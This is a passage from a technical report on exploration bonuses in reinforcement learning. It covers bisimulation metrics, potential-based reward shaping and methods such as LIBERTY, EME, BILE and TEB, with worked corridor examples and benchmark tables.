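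Nabati and colleagues also replaced the hand-designed features with learned ones. Martin and colleagues had listed their reliance on a fixed feature map as a limitation, because it wasn't obvious how to combine the bonus with neural networks that learn their own features. An ordinary value network learns features that fit only its current estimate of value, but Nabati and colleagues trained their features to fit many estimates close to the current one. For each estimate, they calculated an updated value (the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action) and trained the features so that a weighted sum of them could represent that updated value.

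They tested this on nine hard Atari games, with scores scaled so that random play gets 0 and a human gets 1. All the agents below are versions of DQN, a standard deep reinforcement learning agent.

| Features | Exploration | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary value network | Random actions | 0.24 |
| Ordinary value network | Thompson sampling | 0.30 |
| Learned without the task's reward | Thompson sampling | 0.31 |
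| Spectral Bellman Method | Random actions | 0.33 |
| Spectral Bellman Method | Thompson sampling | 0.45 |

The features of the ordinary value network are the closest equivalent to Martin and colleagues' proposal, and they were no better for exploration than features learned without the reward. The new features did clearly better on average, but their median score was 0.24, compared with 0.23 for features learned without the reward, so the advantage came from a minority of the games.

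The matrix Σ doesn't contain rewards, so an irrelevant feature still attracts exploration if the feature map includes it. The method can favour relevant differences only through how it trains the features, and that training gets no reward signal until the agent finds a reward.

### What these games have reached since

The 2017 scores are now mainly of historical interest, and later work has shown how hard it is to attribute such scores to a bonus. In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019), Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues added several bonuses to the same learning agent and trained each version for 200 million frames. The pixel-based pseudo-count reached about 5,000 points on Montezuma's Revenge, more than its inventors had reported, largely because the underlying agent was stronger. Success on that game didn't predict success on other hard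 games, and in easy games the bonuses usually lowered the score. The 2019 experiments didn't include the φ-exploration bonus, but its results in Montezuma's Revenge and Freeway fit the same pattern.

By 2026 the best scores were far higher. Lintunen and Machado (2026), in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, built Wayfarer, an agent that learns skills lasting many steps, such as crossing a room, and uses them alongside single actions. It trained on 200 million frames from one running copy of each game. Mhammedi and Cohan (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, found successful playthroughs with GowU, a search method that can save a game and return to it later. They then used those playthroughs to train agents to play from the start.

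| Game | Human | φ-exploration bonus (2017) | Wayfarer (2026) | GowU (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 4,753 | 2,745 | 4,187 | 196,312 |
| Venture | 1,188 | 1,169 | 1,619 | 6,436 |
| Freeway | 29.6 | 0.0 | 33.7 | not tested |

GowU measures novelty with random network distillation, which does not use the task's reward. It continues from the saved game with the highest score and uses novelty only to break ties. Keeping novelty separate from reward may partly explain its success, but GowU could also return to saved games, a large advantage that neither of the other two agents had.

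Traffic in Freeway is still a problem for learned features. Wayfarer's skills depend on features that change slowly, and in a version trained directly on the screen, the slowest-changing feature tracked the two slowest cars. When Lintunen and Machado also trained the features to help predict the agent's own actions, that feature tracked the chicken's height instead.

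## Can rewards and consequences define the distance between states?

A feature map built to predict value can still include irrelevant features, such as traffic, and each one adds to the bonus. A bisimulation metric instead treats two states as close if they give similar rewards and lead to states that are themselves close. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup introduced it in 2004 in a form that compares two states under every action and keeps the largest difference. Luo and colleagues explain that this maximum is impractical to compute when actions vary continuously, as a robot's movements do, and that it gives weight even to actions that lead to low rewards. Most later work uses a version that Castro proposed in 2020, which compares states only under the agent's current policy.

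### Rewards now and rewards later

For a fixed policy, the distance between states s and s′ is

d(s, s′) = |r(s) − r(s′)| + γ · W(P(s), P(s′))

Here r(s) is the expected next reward in s, P(s) gives the probabilities of the possible next states, and W is the Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance. The Wasserstein distance is like the least work needed to reshape one pile of sand into another, where moving a grain takes more work the further it goes. In this formula, probability takes the place of sand, and the work of moving a unit of probability from one state to another is d itself, the distance between those states.

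The distance therefore appears on both sides of the equation. To solve it, we can start with all distances at zero and apply the formula repeatedly. Each round shrinks the remaining error by at least the factor γ, so the distances converge to a single solution.

Two states in the corridor that differ only in the number on the display are at distance zero if the policy ignores the display, because both give the same reward and have identical next-state probabilities.

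The distance would be zero even if the display ran through a long fixed sequence, whereas bonuses that only filter out randomness fail in this case. Let D be the largest distance between any two states that differ only in the display. Their rewards are equal, and we can pair up their next states so that each pair again differs only in the display. Hence D ≤ γD, which is possible only if D = 0, so the display gets a weight of zero without anyone having to specify it.

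### Distant states can have nearly equal values

The distance also limits how much the values of two states can differ:

|V(s) − V(s′)| ≤ d(s, s′)

Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021), in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*, credit Castro with this bound and extend it to other weightings of present and future rewards. The proof is by induction on the number of rewards the agent looks ahead. If it looks only one reward ahead, the values differ by |r(s) − r(s′)|, which is at most d. Suppose the bound holds for n rewards. With n + 1 rewards, the values differ by at most the difference in the first reward plus γ times the difference in the average next value. For any pairing of the next states, the average next values differ by at most the average distance within the pairs, and W is the smallest such average distance. So the bound holds for n + 1 rewards too.

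States at distance zero therefore have equal values under the policy. Exploration researchers often also conclude that a bonus for large distances sends the agent towards large differences in value. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023) make this argument for their method LIBERTY in *Efficient Potential-based Exploration in Reinforcement Learning using Inverse Dynamic Bisimulation Metric*. *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) cites the bound when it proposes the metric as a source of bonuses.

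But the bound works in only one direction, so two states with similar values can still be far apart. Let A be position 10 with the key and B be position 9 with the key, and let the agent follow the best policy. In A, the agent receives a reward of 1 and the attempt ends. In B, it receives 0 and moves to A. With γ = 0.9, the states' values are 1 and 0.9, a difference of 0.1. Their distance is 1 for the difference in immediate reward, plus 0.9 times the distance between their next states, which are the end of the attempt and A. That distance is also 1, so the total is 1.9.

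The distance is so much larger because it compares the rewards one step at a time. When nothing is random,

d = Σₜ γᵗ |rₜ − r′ₜ|, whereas |V − V′| = |Σₜ γᵗ (rₜ − r′ₜ)|

A's reward comes first and B's comes second. The distance adds the two reward mismatches, but they nearly cancel in the difference between the values. Under the best policy, the distance between any two corridor states that differ in more than the display is the sum of their values. The starting state is 0.48 away from the next state on the way to the key, although their values differ by only 0.025.

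It still makes sense to distinguish A from B, because the agent has to act differently in them. But the size of the distance between them doesn't measure how much is at stake, since a reward that comes one step later can produce as large a distance as a reward that never comes.

### From a distance to a bonus

The distance can be used in the pseudo-count from the second section, where each past visit adds exp(−d) to a state's count. After 100 visits to A, the same state with a different number on the display would also have a count of 100, while B would have a count of 15. The bonus would shrink with experience, as a measure of novelty should.

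*Rethinking Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Effective Metric-Based Exploration Bonus* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) introduced EME, the successor to LIBERTY. EME gives the agent a bonus based on the distance between successive states, so a step earns a bonus if it changes the agent's prospects, however often the agent has taken it before. With the plain bisimulation metric, an agent could step back and forth between A and B and collect a bonus of 1.9 each time, whereas opening the door gives a reward of 1 and ends the attempt. The true distance would shrink once the policy no longer led to the door, but by then the agent would have learned to move back and forth instead of opening it.

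Similar loops have occurred in practice. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) describes a soccer robot that was rewarded for touching the ball and learned to stand next to it and vibrate. Another agent, rewarded for riding a bicycle towards a goal, rode in small circles.

Potential-based shaping prevents such loops. The designer chooses a function Φ of the state, called the potential, and adds

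F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each step from s to s′. In LIBERTY the potential is the distance from an anchor, the initial state s₀, so Φ(s) = d(s, s₀). The agent gains when it moves away from the start and pays when it comes back. Over an attempt of N steps, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The sum telescopes because every potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. In the corridor, with distances taken from the best policy, the first step towards the key gives a reward of 0.435. Stepping back gives −0.483, which is discounted to −0.435 because it comes one step later, so the detour's total reward is zero.

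The term Φ(s₀) is the same whatever the agent does. Ng, Harada and Russell used this in 1999 to prove that shaping leaves the set of best policies unchanged in tasks that never end or that end in a single absorbing state. When an attempt can end elsewhere, the term γᴺΦ(s_N) can change which policy is best. Suppose the corridor has a limit of 15 actions, and the designer sets the potential to zero when the door opens but not when time runs out. An agent that waits at the door with the key until the end collects 0.253 in shaping rewards, while opening the door is worth only 0.229. Forbes and colleagues describe the remedy that Grześ proved in 2017, which is to set the potential to zero at the end of every attempt, however it ends. LIBERTY's definition of the potential does not include this rule.

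With that correction and a fixed potential, every attempt earns the same total bonus, which for LIBERTY is zero because the start is at distance zero from itself. The bonus can guide an agent only while the agent's value estimates are incomplete. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that how well it does so depends on the initial values of those estimates. In the corridor, each correct step after the first and before the door earns −0.023, so an agent whose estimates all start at zero will rate the correct step slightly lower than the steps it hasn't tried. Subtracting a constant from the potential removes this penalty without changing how it ranks states.

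### When the potential changes during learning

LIBERTY's potential changes over time because it depends on a distance that the agent is still learning, and that distance depends on a policy that is also changing.

Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that the guarantee can survive this. The agent has to use the potential at the time of each visit:

F = γΦₜ₊₁(sₜ₊₁) − Φₜ(sₜ)

The shaping reward then adds a state's potential on arrival and subtracts the same value on leaving, so the sum still telescopes. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this result to keep improving a potential throughout training.

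If a program instead computes both terms with the latest version of the potential, the sum has a remainder:

Σₜ γᵗ [Φₜ₋₁(sₜ) − Φₜ(sₜ)]

The remainder depends on which states the agent visits, and it adds reward for states whose potential drops between the agent's arrival and departure. LIBERTY's formula uses the same distance function for both terms, with no time index, so its guarantee doesn't cover updates during an attempt. Updating the distance only between attempts would avoid the remainder.

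Forbes and colleagues extended the guarantee to potentials that depend on anything, including the whole history of training. The original theorem doesn't cover most exploration bonuses, because they change with experience. The extended guarantee holds if, at every step, the current action doesn't affect the expected difference between the discounted final potential and the current one. One of their methods converts an exploration bonus into a form the guarantee covers. As *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) explains, the agent keeps its bonuses until the last step of the attempt and then loses the accumulated amount. In a small grid world with a key and a locked door, and in another with a cliff, the conversions kept agents from settling on a suboptimal policy.

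### Adding the agent's own actions

LIBERTY's distance has a third term, in addition to those for rewards and next states. It uses an inverse-dynamics model, a neural network that predicts from two successive states which action led from the first to the second. The term is γ times the difference between the model's predictions for the two states being compared. Wang and colleagues added it because, in Super Mario Bros. levels with randomly moving monsters, an agent could collect a large bonus without doing anything useful. They wanted the distance to reflect changes that the agent had caused.

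The term can only partly achieve this. It adds distance between states in which the agent acts differently, but it can't remove distance the monsters have already produced. It also adds distance that is irrelevant to reward, since two equally good routes count as different if one goes left and the other right.

EME uses the policy directly. Its third term is γ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the agent's action probabilities in the two states, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ:

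KL = Σₐ π(a|s) · ln[π(a|s) / π(a|s′)]

If an agent steps left with probability 0.9 in one state and 0.1 in the other, and otherwise steps right, the divergence is 1.76. With γ = 0.9, this adds 1.58 to the distance, even if left and right are equally good. That is more than the reward for opening the corridor's door.

The extra terms help in practice because, until the agent finds a reward, the plain bisimulation distance between any two states is zero and only these terms can distinguish them.

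The inverse-dynamics term substantially improved LIBERTY's scores in experiments with six simulated robots, including a running cheetah and a hopper. Wang and colleagues gave the robots their accumulated reward only every 10, 20, 30 or 40 steps. Across the six robots at delays of 10 and 40 steps, LIBERTY had the best score in nine of 12 comparisons, and removing the term lowered its score in all 12. With a delay of 10, for example, the cheetah's score fell from 2,973 to 1,783.

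Without the term that compares actions, LIBERTY also scored below RIDE in 10 of the 12 cases. RIDE gives a bonus for change in learned features, measured by ordinary geometric distance without using rewards. So in these tests, LIBERTY's lead depended on comparing actions, because a distance built only from rewards and next states usually didn't beat one built without rewards.

Wang and colleagues also trained the cheetah on the bonus alone and divided its possible states into 100 bins. LIBERTY reached about 72% of them, compared with 69% for RIDE and 53% for random network distillation. A fixed potential would give every complete attempt nearly the same total bonus, so this coverage must have come from unfinished value estimates or from the changing distance, and it isn't evidence that the final objective favours exploration.

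### What gets lost in the approximation

Agents with cameras can't list all their states and solve for the distances exactly, so they learn a feature map instead. A training step takes two remembered moments and adds the difference between their rewards to γ times the distance between their predicted next states. It then adjusts the feature map so that the distance between the two moments matches this sum.

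The EME paper, which shares three authors with the LIBERTY paper, objects to two shortcuts in this procedure. The first replaces the Wasserstein distance with a variant, the 2-Wasserstein distance, that has a simple formula for bell-shaped distributions. The proof that a unique bisimulation metric exists applies to this variant only if the environment and the policy are deterministic. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong pointed out the same gap in 2021 and assumed that the metric exists.

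The second shortcut compares the rewards of two sampled actions instead of the average rewards used in the definition. Suppose two states are identical, and in each the agent chooses with equal probability between an action that gives a reward of 1 and one that gives 0. The average reward is ½ in both states, so the true difference is zero. But two sampled rewards differ half the time, so the learned difference averages ½. The value bound still holds, but it's looser.

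To correct this, EME uses an identity that holds for independent samples:

(r̄ − r̄′)² = E[(r − r′)²] − Var(r) − Var(r′)

In the coin example this gives ½ − ¼ − ¼ = 0, as it should. EME estimates the variances by training several reward models and measuring how much their predictions differ. But the models' predictions differ over the reward for a single action, while the variances in the identity are across actions. Once all the models have learned that one action gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0, their predictions match, the correction disappears, and the sampled difference averages ½ again.

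EME also avoids the Wasserstein distance by comparing independently sampled next states. Luo and colleagues note that this sampling can give a positive distance between states with identical rewards and consequences. Suppose we compare position 5 with itself when the agent steps left or right at random. The Wasserstein distance matches position 4 with 4 and 6 with 6, which gives a distance of zero. Independent samples match 4 with 6 half the time, so position 5 can have a positive distance from itself.

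The pairing that minimizes expected distance never gives a larger expected distance than an independent pairing, and the policy term is never negative, so EME's distance is at least as large as the bisimulation metric for every pair of states. It satisfies the value bound, but more loosely than the metric it replaces. Wang and colleagues found the same fault with LIBERTY's learned distance.

### Scaling by disagreement

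The reward models have a second job in EME. Since a distance between successive states doesn't fade with experience, the method multiplies it by a factor that depends on the models' disagreement ζ:

bonus = d(sₜ, sₜ₊₁) · min(max(ζ, 1), M)

The factor is 1 where the models have seen plenty of data and agree, and it rises to at most M (10 by default) where they disagree, as they may in unfamiliar places. This is close to treating relevance as what the agent could still learn about reward.

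Because of the lower limit of 1, a fully explored state still earns the whole distance as a bonus, and disagreement has no effect until the variance of the predictions exceeds 1. If all predictions lie between 0 and 1, their variance can't exceed 0.25, so disagreement never affects the bonus. Setting M to 1 hurt performance considerably in Wang and colleagues' tests, so the predictions there must have covered a wider range. A designer with a success reward of 1 would have to check the range of the predictions before relying on the factor. Performance was also lower with 12 models than with six or nine.

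### Where the methods succeed and fail

Wang and colleagues compared success rates in three kinds of environment. LIBERTY reached 0.73 on Robosuite, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks such as opening a door, but 0.00 on MiniGrid, a family of grid mazes, and 0.13 on Habitat, which simulates real indoor spaces. RIDE reached 0.52 on Robosuite, 0.93 on MiniGrid and 0.19 on Habitat.

LIBERTY's zero on MiniGrid exaggerates its weakness, because the more detailed results show that its performance depends on the maze. In the noisy versions below, some blocks change colour at every step.

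| MiniGrid task | RIDE | LIBERTY | EME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven rooms | 0.67 | 0.12 | 0.67 |
| Seven rooms, noisy | 0.65 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| Key corridor | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.91 |
| Key corridor, noisy | 0.81 | 0.00 | 0.91 |
| Obstructed maze | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Obstructed maze, noisy | 0.89 | 0.51 | 0.95 |

In the key corridor, which is much like the one in this report's running example, the agent has to find a key in another room before it can reach an object behind a locked door, and it gets no reward until it has done both. LIBERTY did well on the robots with delayed rewards, but they received a reward every few steps, so a distance that depends on reward had rewards to use from the beginning.

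EME solved all six tasks, and its clearest advantage over RIDE was in the noisy mazes. Unlike EME, RIDE also depends on a visit count. It divides its bonus by the square root of the number of times the agent has visited a state in the current attempt. Without that division, RIDE's success rate on MiniGrid fell from 0.93 to 0.00.

EME and LIBERTY each beat the other in nine of 18 cases on six simulated robots, with rewards delayed by 10, 20 or 30 steps. One of EME's wins, on the cheetah with a 20-step delay, is over a LIBERTY score of 273. That score is probably a misprint, as LIBERTY scored 2,619 with a 10-step delay and 2,039 with a 30-step delay. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that EME isn't consistently the best when rewards are less sparse.

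They also found that a feature map can discard too much information. Performance declined when they computed EME's distance on features trained with a bisimulation metric. The features had become so compact that all states looked alike, and the bonus soon fell close to zero.

### Tests with distracting backgrounds

These comparisons don't show whether the learned distances ignore irrelevant change. Luo and colleagues tested this directly for five methods that learn behavioural metrics, a family that includes bisimulation metrics. They used simulated robots in 370 combinations of task and noise, with noise such as random numbers added to the sensor readings or videos playing in the background.

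For each feature map, they measured the average distance p between states that differ only in noise and the average distance n between randomly chosen states. Their denoising factor, (n − p)/(n + p), equals 1 if noise has no effect on the features and 0 if states that differ only in noise are as far apart, on average, as randomly chosen states.

Feature maps trained only to match a behavioural metric filtered out some noise. But they did worse than those trained on self-prediction, in which a network predicts the features of the next state from the current features and the action. Adding a metric to self-prediction generally did not improve the results.

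Layer normalisation, a standard technique that keeps features on a common scale, often made more difference than the metric. On a task where a robot finger must turn an object to a target, normalisation raised the score of DeepMDP, which uses self-prediction but no metric, from 168 to 926. SimSR, the best metric method on tasks with sensor readings, scored 917 with normalisation. DBC, a metric method often used as a baseline, scored 96.

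The study also casts doubt on earlier evidence, which usually came from testing these metrics with black-and-white background videos. Luo and colleagues found that such videos barely made the tasks harder, even for agents without a metric, while random noise in every background pixel made them much harder.

None of these agents used the distance as an exploration bonus, so a metric could still help exploration. But the results weaken one reason to expect that, because agents trained with a simpler objective ignored distractions at least as well.

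### Comparing longer stretches of experience

The usual training target includes only one real reward from each state, and the rest of the target comes from a distance that the agent is still learning. If nearly all rewards are zero, the agent has little to learn that distance from. Two related methods try to compare more of the future at once.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Abstract and Explore*, replace the difference in reward with a difference in successor features. These are the discounted sum of the features the agent expects to encounter from now on:

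ψ(s, a) = E[φ(sₜ) + γφ(sₜ₊₁) + γ²φ(sₜ₊₂) + …]

Two states are similar if they lead the agent to similar next states and similar longer-term futures. The agent can learn this similarity without receiving a reward.

*Temporal Dependency-Aware Trajectory-Level Behavioural Metric for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares whole trajectories, the sequences of states that the agent passes through. One part of the method identifies the pivotal states in a trajectory and another estimates its total reward, so that a few pivotal states can count for more than the rest. The paper reports better exploration than earlier methods in environments whose layout changes with every attempt.

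Estimating a trajectory's total reward still requires rewards to learn from, but successor features (ψ) can be learned without them. If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, the value is the same weighted sum of ψ. Comparing ψ alone ignores those weights, so two futures can be far apart merely because they differ in features that don't affect the reward, such as the traffic passing a window.

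## How can relevance be learned before any reward is found?

To learn that traffic doesn't matter, an agent has to compare situations that lead to different rewards. But designers add an exploration bonus because rewards are rare. A bonus that depends on relevance therefore requires the information it is meant to help the agent find.

For bisimulation metrics, this circularity has an exact form. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong give the metric two adjustable weights. The weight c_R multiplies the difference in rewards, and c_T, which is below 1, multiplies the distance between the next states. (The formula in the previous section used 1 and γ.) They prove that the largest distance D between any two states satisfies

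D ≤ c_R / (1 − c_T) × Δ

where Δ is the largest difference in expected reward between two states under the current policy. To see why, note that the reward part of any distance is at most c_R·Δ and that no two next states are further apart than D. So D ≤ c_R·Δ + c_T·D, and solving for D gives the bound.

With c_R = 1, c_T = 0.9 and a reward of 1 at the door, distances in the corridor can't exceed 10. But until the agent first opens the door, every reward in its memory is zero, so the metric it learns puts all 1,000 states at distance zero from each other. Nothing the agent does earns a bonus, including picking up the key. The original metric, which compares states under every action, would in principle still separate the states, because some sequence of actions opens the door. But an agent can't calculate that metric without knowing that opening the door gives a reward.

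The first reward helps only a little. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong also prove that, in a deterministic environment, the average distance between two states drawn from the agent's long-run experience is c_R/(1 − c_T) times their average difference in reward. Suppose this factor is 10 and a policy collects a reward of 1 once every 10,000 steps. Two randomly chosen steps then have about a 2 in 10,000 chance of differing in reward, so the average distance is 0.002. About 90% of that comes from pairs that include the rewarded step or one of the 21 steps before it. The distance still barely distinguishes the agent's other states from one another.

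### How a feature map collapses

An agent with a camera learns a feature map whose distances should match the metric. While all rewards are zero, the target distance between two remembered moments is γ times the distance between their predicted next states. If distances start at about 1 and γ is 0.9, they fall to roughly 0.9 once the network has matched its targets, then to 0.81, and to 0.005 after fifty rounds. The network ends up mapping all states to nearly the same point, a failure called representation collapse.

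Collapse does more damage than removing the bonus would, because the policy usually uses the same features. If those features no longer encode whether the agent holds the key, the agent can't learn to act differently after picking it up.

Collapse can also affect agents without a metric. A value network trained only on zero rewards can fit them perfectly by always outputting zero, which requires no information about the state. *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that in sparse-reward environments the features can shrink to a few dimensions or even to zero, and it attributes part of the poor performance to this loss rather than to a lack of exploration. According to *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022), agents can recover from collapse, but their policies don't improve until then. Its remedy trains the network to remain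 able to output linear functions of its initial features. This preserves information about the state without selecting the information that matters to the task.

### Prediction error as a substitute for reward

As a fix, Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021) added the error of a dynamics model, a network that predicts the next state's features, to the agent's reward. States then differ in reward even when the task gives no reward. They also trained the features so that the agent's action could be predicted from them. Finally, they limited the features' size, because distances can grow without bound if the model keeps predicting next states that are further apart than the current ones.

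They tested the repair on a pole-balancing task with the rewarded range of angles cut to 1% of its usual size. The older metric method DBC struggled, while a standard agent without a metric did well. When they added random numbers to the state, the standard agent failed too, but an agent with the size limit and the prediction-error reward still solved the task. On a version of Mountain Car, where a car must climb a hill to get its reward, every agent without the prediction-error reward earned almost no reward.

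However, this reward doesn't help if the features have already collapsed completely. The next state's features are then always the same, so the model predicts them perfectly and the extra reward is zero as well. The action-prediction task can still separate the features, because two identical points give no information about the action taken between them.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *BILE*, put the prediction error directly into the distance:

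d(s, s′) = |r(s) − r(s′)| + (α/2)·[e(s) + e(s′)] + γ · E[distance between the next states]

Here e(s) is the gap between the predicted and the actual next state, and α sets its weight. The two errors are added, so they don't cancel when they are equal. When all rewards are zero and the dynamics model is fixed, the equation has a simple solution:

d(s, s′) = u(s) + u(s′), with u(s) = (α/2) · E[e₀ + γe₁ + γ²e₂ + …]

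where e₀ is the error in state s, e₁ the error one step later, and so on. Substituting this sum for d on the right-hand side of the first equation gives the same sum back. So before the first reward, BILE's distance doesn't compare the two states at all. It adds up how unpredictable the future is from each of them.

Suppose that, in the version of the corridor where the display changes only while the agent is at position 3, the agent's policy is to stay at position 3 once it arrives and to keep stepping right from any position further right. Let the prediction error be 1 at position 3 and 0 elsewhere. With γ = 0.9, two states at position 3 that differ only in the displayed number are 10α apart, while the states at position 9 with and without the key are at distance zero. The formula therefore separates states that differ only in nuisance variation and merges states that differ in the key.

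It also assigns each state at position 3 a distance of 10α from itself. The encoder can only approximate its target, because the distance between a point and itself is always zero.

Wang and colleagues point out that the prediction error fades as the model improves, which leaves the real rewards to shape the metric. But the agent needs the error until it finds a reward, and how long the error lasts depends on how predictable the environment is. In a deterministic maze with a distant goal, the error may disappear before the agent finds the reward, and the features can then collapse. In a noisy environment, the error may never disappear.

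### Moving in random directions

BILE's bonus doesn't pay for distance as such. At the start of each attempt the agent draws a random vector z, and each step from s to s′ earns

b = [φ(s) − φ(s′)] · z

where φ is the learned feature map. Apart from discounting, the bonuses over an attempt add up to [φ(first state) − φ(last state)] · z. An agent that walks back and forth earns nothing overall, and one that ends up far away in the direction set by z earns the most. The policy receives z as an input, so it can learn to go to different places for different vectors.

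Wang and colleagues tested BILE on three kinds of task:

- In Habitat's simulated homes, they measured how much of the map came into the agent's view. BILE revealed more than any of the methods they compared it with, including LIBERTY and EME.
- On four robot-arm tasks from Robosuite, with five training runs each, it performed best and EME came second.
- On four MiniGrid mazes, with three runs each, it solved every task. One was a key corridor of the kind on which LIBERTY had a success rate of zero.

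They also report that BILE stayed ahead when they added a noisy TV to the mazes. This is evidence against the worst case in the corridor example, and the random vector may explain the result. An agent watching a flickering display moves around in feature space but not steadily in any one direction, so it collects little reward.

The main ablations, which remove or vary one part of a method, also concern this vector. Performance dropped on a pick-and-place task when the policy didn't receive z as input. In Habitat, vectors with 16 or 32 numbers worked better than shorter or longer ones. These tests don't establish how much the prediction error contributes to the distance, or whether another feature map that avoids collapse would have worked as well.

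### Sampling rewards from a predictor

TEB, the method in *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric*, keeps the metric's reward term but replaces the observed rewards with predicted ones. For each state and action, a network outputs the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a normal distribution, with σ at least 0.0001, and TEB samples the reward from that distribution. The network learns to predict the discounted sum of the next few rewards, which spreads each reward over the steps leading up to it.

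That minimum keeps the distances above zero. If two states both have a mean of zero and the same σ, their sampled rewards differ on average by

E|r̂ − r̂′| = 2σ/√π ≈ 1.13σ

The average distance between unrewarded states is therefore positive and at most c_R/(1 − c_T) times this amount. The TEB paper proves this and concludes that the encoder always has something to learn from.

The limit depends on σ. In the robot experiments, c_R is 1 and c_T is 0.97, so the limit is about 38σ. Training favors a small σ when the predictions are accurate. If the predictor has seen only zero rewards, it should learn to predict zero with the smallest permitted σ, which lowers the limit to 0.004. By comparison, a reward difference of 1 can produce distances of up to 33. The protection is therefore strongest early in training and nearly gone by the time the predictor assigns zero reward with minimal σ.

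The noise also carries no information about the task. If σ is the same everywhere and all means are zero, the only solution to the distance equation makes every pair of states equally far apart. In the corridor, with σ = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the distance is 1.13 whether two states differ in the number on the display, differ in the key, or are the same state.

Researchers disagree about whether this is a fault. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, argue for averaging the absolute differences between individual rewards, as TEB does, instead of comparing average rewards. In their example, two states have the same average reward, but the agent has to use different actions to get it, and the usual metric can miss that. The average absolute difference separates these states, but it can also be positive between identical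 states, as in the previous section's coin example, so a positive value doesn't show that two states differ.

An earlier metric, MICo, has the same property. *MICo* (2021) shows that a state's distance from itself is zero only if its future under the policy is deterministic, and otherwise reflects how spread out its possible futures are. Luo and colleagues compared how well different metrics filtered out noise and found that MICo did relatively poorly, which they link to this self-distance.

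### What TEB's experiments test

TEB uses the distance as a potential for reward shaping, measuring how far a state is from an anchor. The anchor combines the average reward and the average predicted next state in a batch of remembered steps, so the agent earns a bonus for moving away from what is typical in its experience. In tests on three tasks, this anchor worked better than the initial state or a randomly chosen state.

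The main experiments used six robot-arm tasks from MetaWorld, in which the agent learned from camera images and sparse rewards. The table gives the best success rate each method reached, averaged over three training runs. ICM is a widely used prediction-error bonus. RAP learns features with a bisimulation metric but has no bonus.

| Task | TEB | ICM | RAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-out-of-hole | 93.1% | 76.1% | 50.2% |
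| Pick-place | 98.2% | 95.5% | 77.6% |
| Push-back | 98.4% | 0.0% | 65.0% |
| Box-close | 96.8% | 97.3% | 97.0% |
| Stick-pull | 87.9% | 71.5% | 62.7% |
| Coffee-push | 91.7% | 87.0% | 79.1% |

The lead is large on three tasks, though it is based on only three runs. The weight of the bonus also varied 200-fold, from 0.05 for Stick-pull to 10 for Push-back, though it was 1 for most tasks. The TEB paper describes the choice as simple because the weight is set to keep the initial bonus below 0.05.

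The ablations are better evidence that the repair works. On two of three tasks, removing the bonus lowered success, and also removing the metric-trained features lowered it further. Adding those features to ICM and to CeSD, a method that learns a varied set of skills, improved both. The predictor also improves the features, since in a version without the bonus, a metric with predicted rewards beat one with real rewards on most tasks.

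These gains could still come from preventing collapse rather than from recognising what is relevant. A more informative comparison would replace the learned σ with a constant. If performance stayed the same, the noise would only be keeping the states apart.

TEB's designers could reply that σ isn't constant, since the network learns it for each state and action. This does help once rewards start to vary. Suppose the agent has opened the corridor's door a few times, and at position 9 with the key the predictor gives a mean of 0.5 and a σ of 0.4. Without the key it is certain of zero. The reward terms for three pairs of states at position 9 are then:

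| Difference | Reward term |
|---|---|
| Key or no key | 0.54 |
| Display, without the key | 0.0001 |
| Display, with the key | 0.45 |

The predictor has learned that the key matters, and it ignores the display where its reward prediction is certain. Where the prediction is uncertain, a change in the display counts almost as much as a change in the key. Before the first reward, there is also no variation in reward from which to learn σ, so any differences in σ come from the network's initialization and how well it has fitted the zero rewards so far.

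TEB's exploration was also tested without any reward, in two-dimensional mazes with ten runs per method. After 100,000 steps, TEB had covered 87% and 85% of two square mazes, compared with 71% and 66% for CeSD, the best earlier method in those mazes. In a maze with a bottleneck, the two methods were almost level at 47% and 46%.

These are good results for coverage, but they can't show that TEB finds what is relevant, because the mazes had no rewards. They had no distracting scenery either, because the agent saw only its two position coordinates. TEB measured distances between those coordinates directly, without training an encoder. Once the predictor has learned that rewards are zero, the bonus mainly encourages the agent to move away from the average of its past positions. That is a sensible way to cover a maze, but it would work equally well whatever the task was.

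### Exploring broadly, then narrowing

In a staged method, the agent first explores without weighting new states by relevance, which is still unknown. Once rewards arrive, it concentrates on the features that seem to predict them.

*Autonomous Functional Locomotion in a Tendon-Driven Limb via Limited Experience* (2018) describes an early example, a robotic limb that learned to drive a treadmill. Ten numbers defined each movement, and the limb tried random combinations until its reward passed a threshold. It then tried variations on its best movement so far, making them smaller as the reward rose. This narrows the search in all ten dimensions at once, but it doesn't identify which dimensions matter.

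*Human-inspired, Task-Dimension-Guided Exploration for Efficient Learning in High Dimensions* describes an experiment in which participants had to work out a customer's taste by arranging foods. Only two of the foods' properties affected the reward, and nobody told the participants which ones or how many. They tended to test one property at a time, and those who did this more often were more likely to get a full score.

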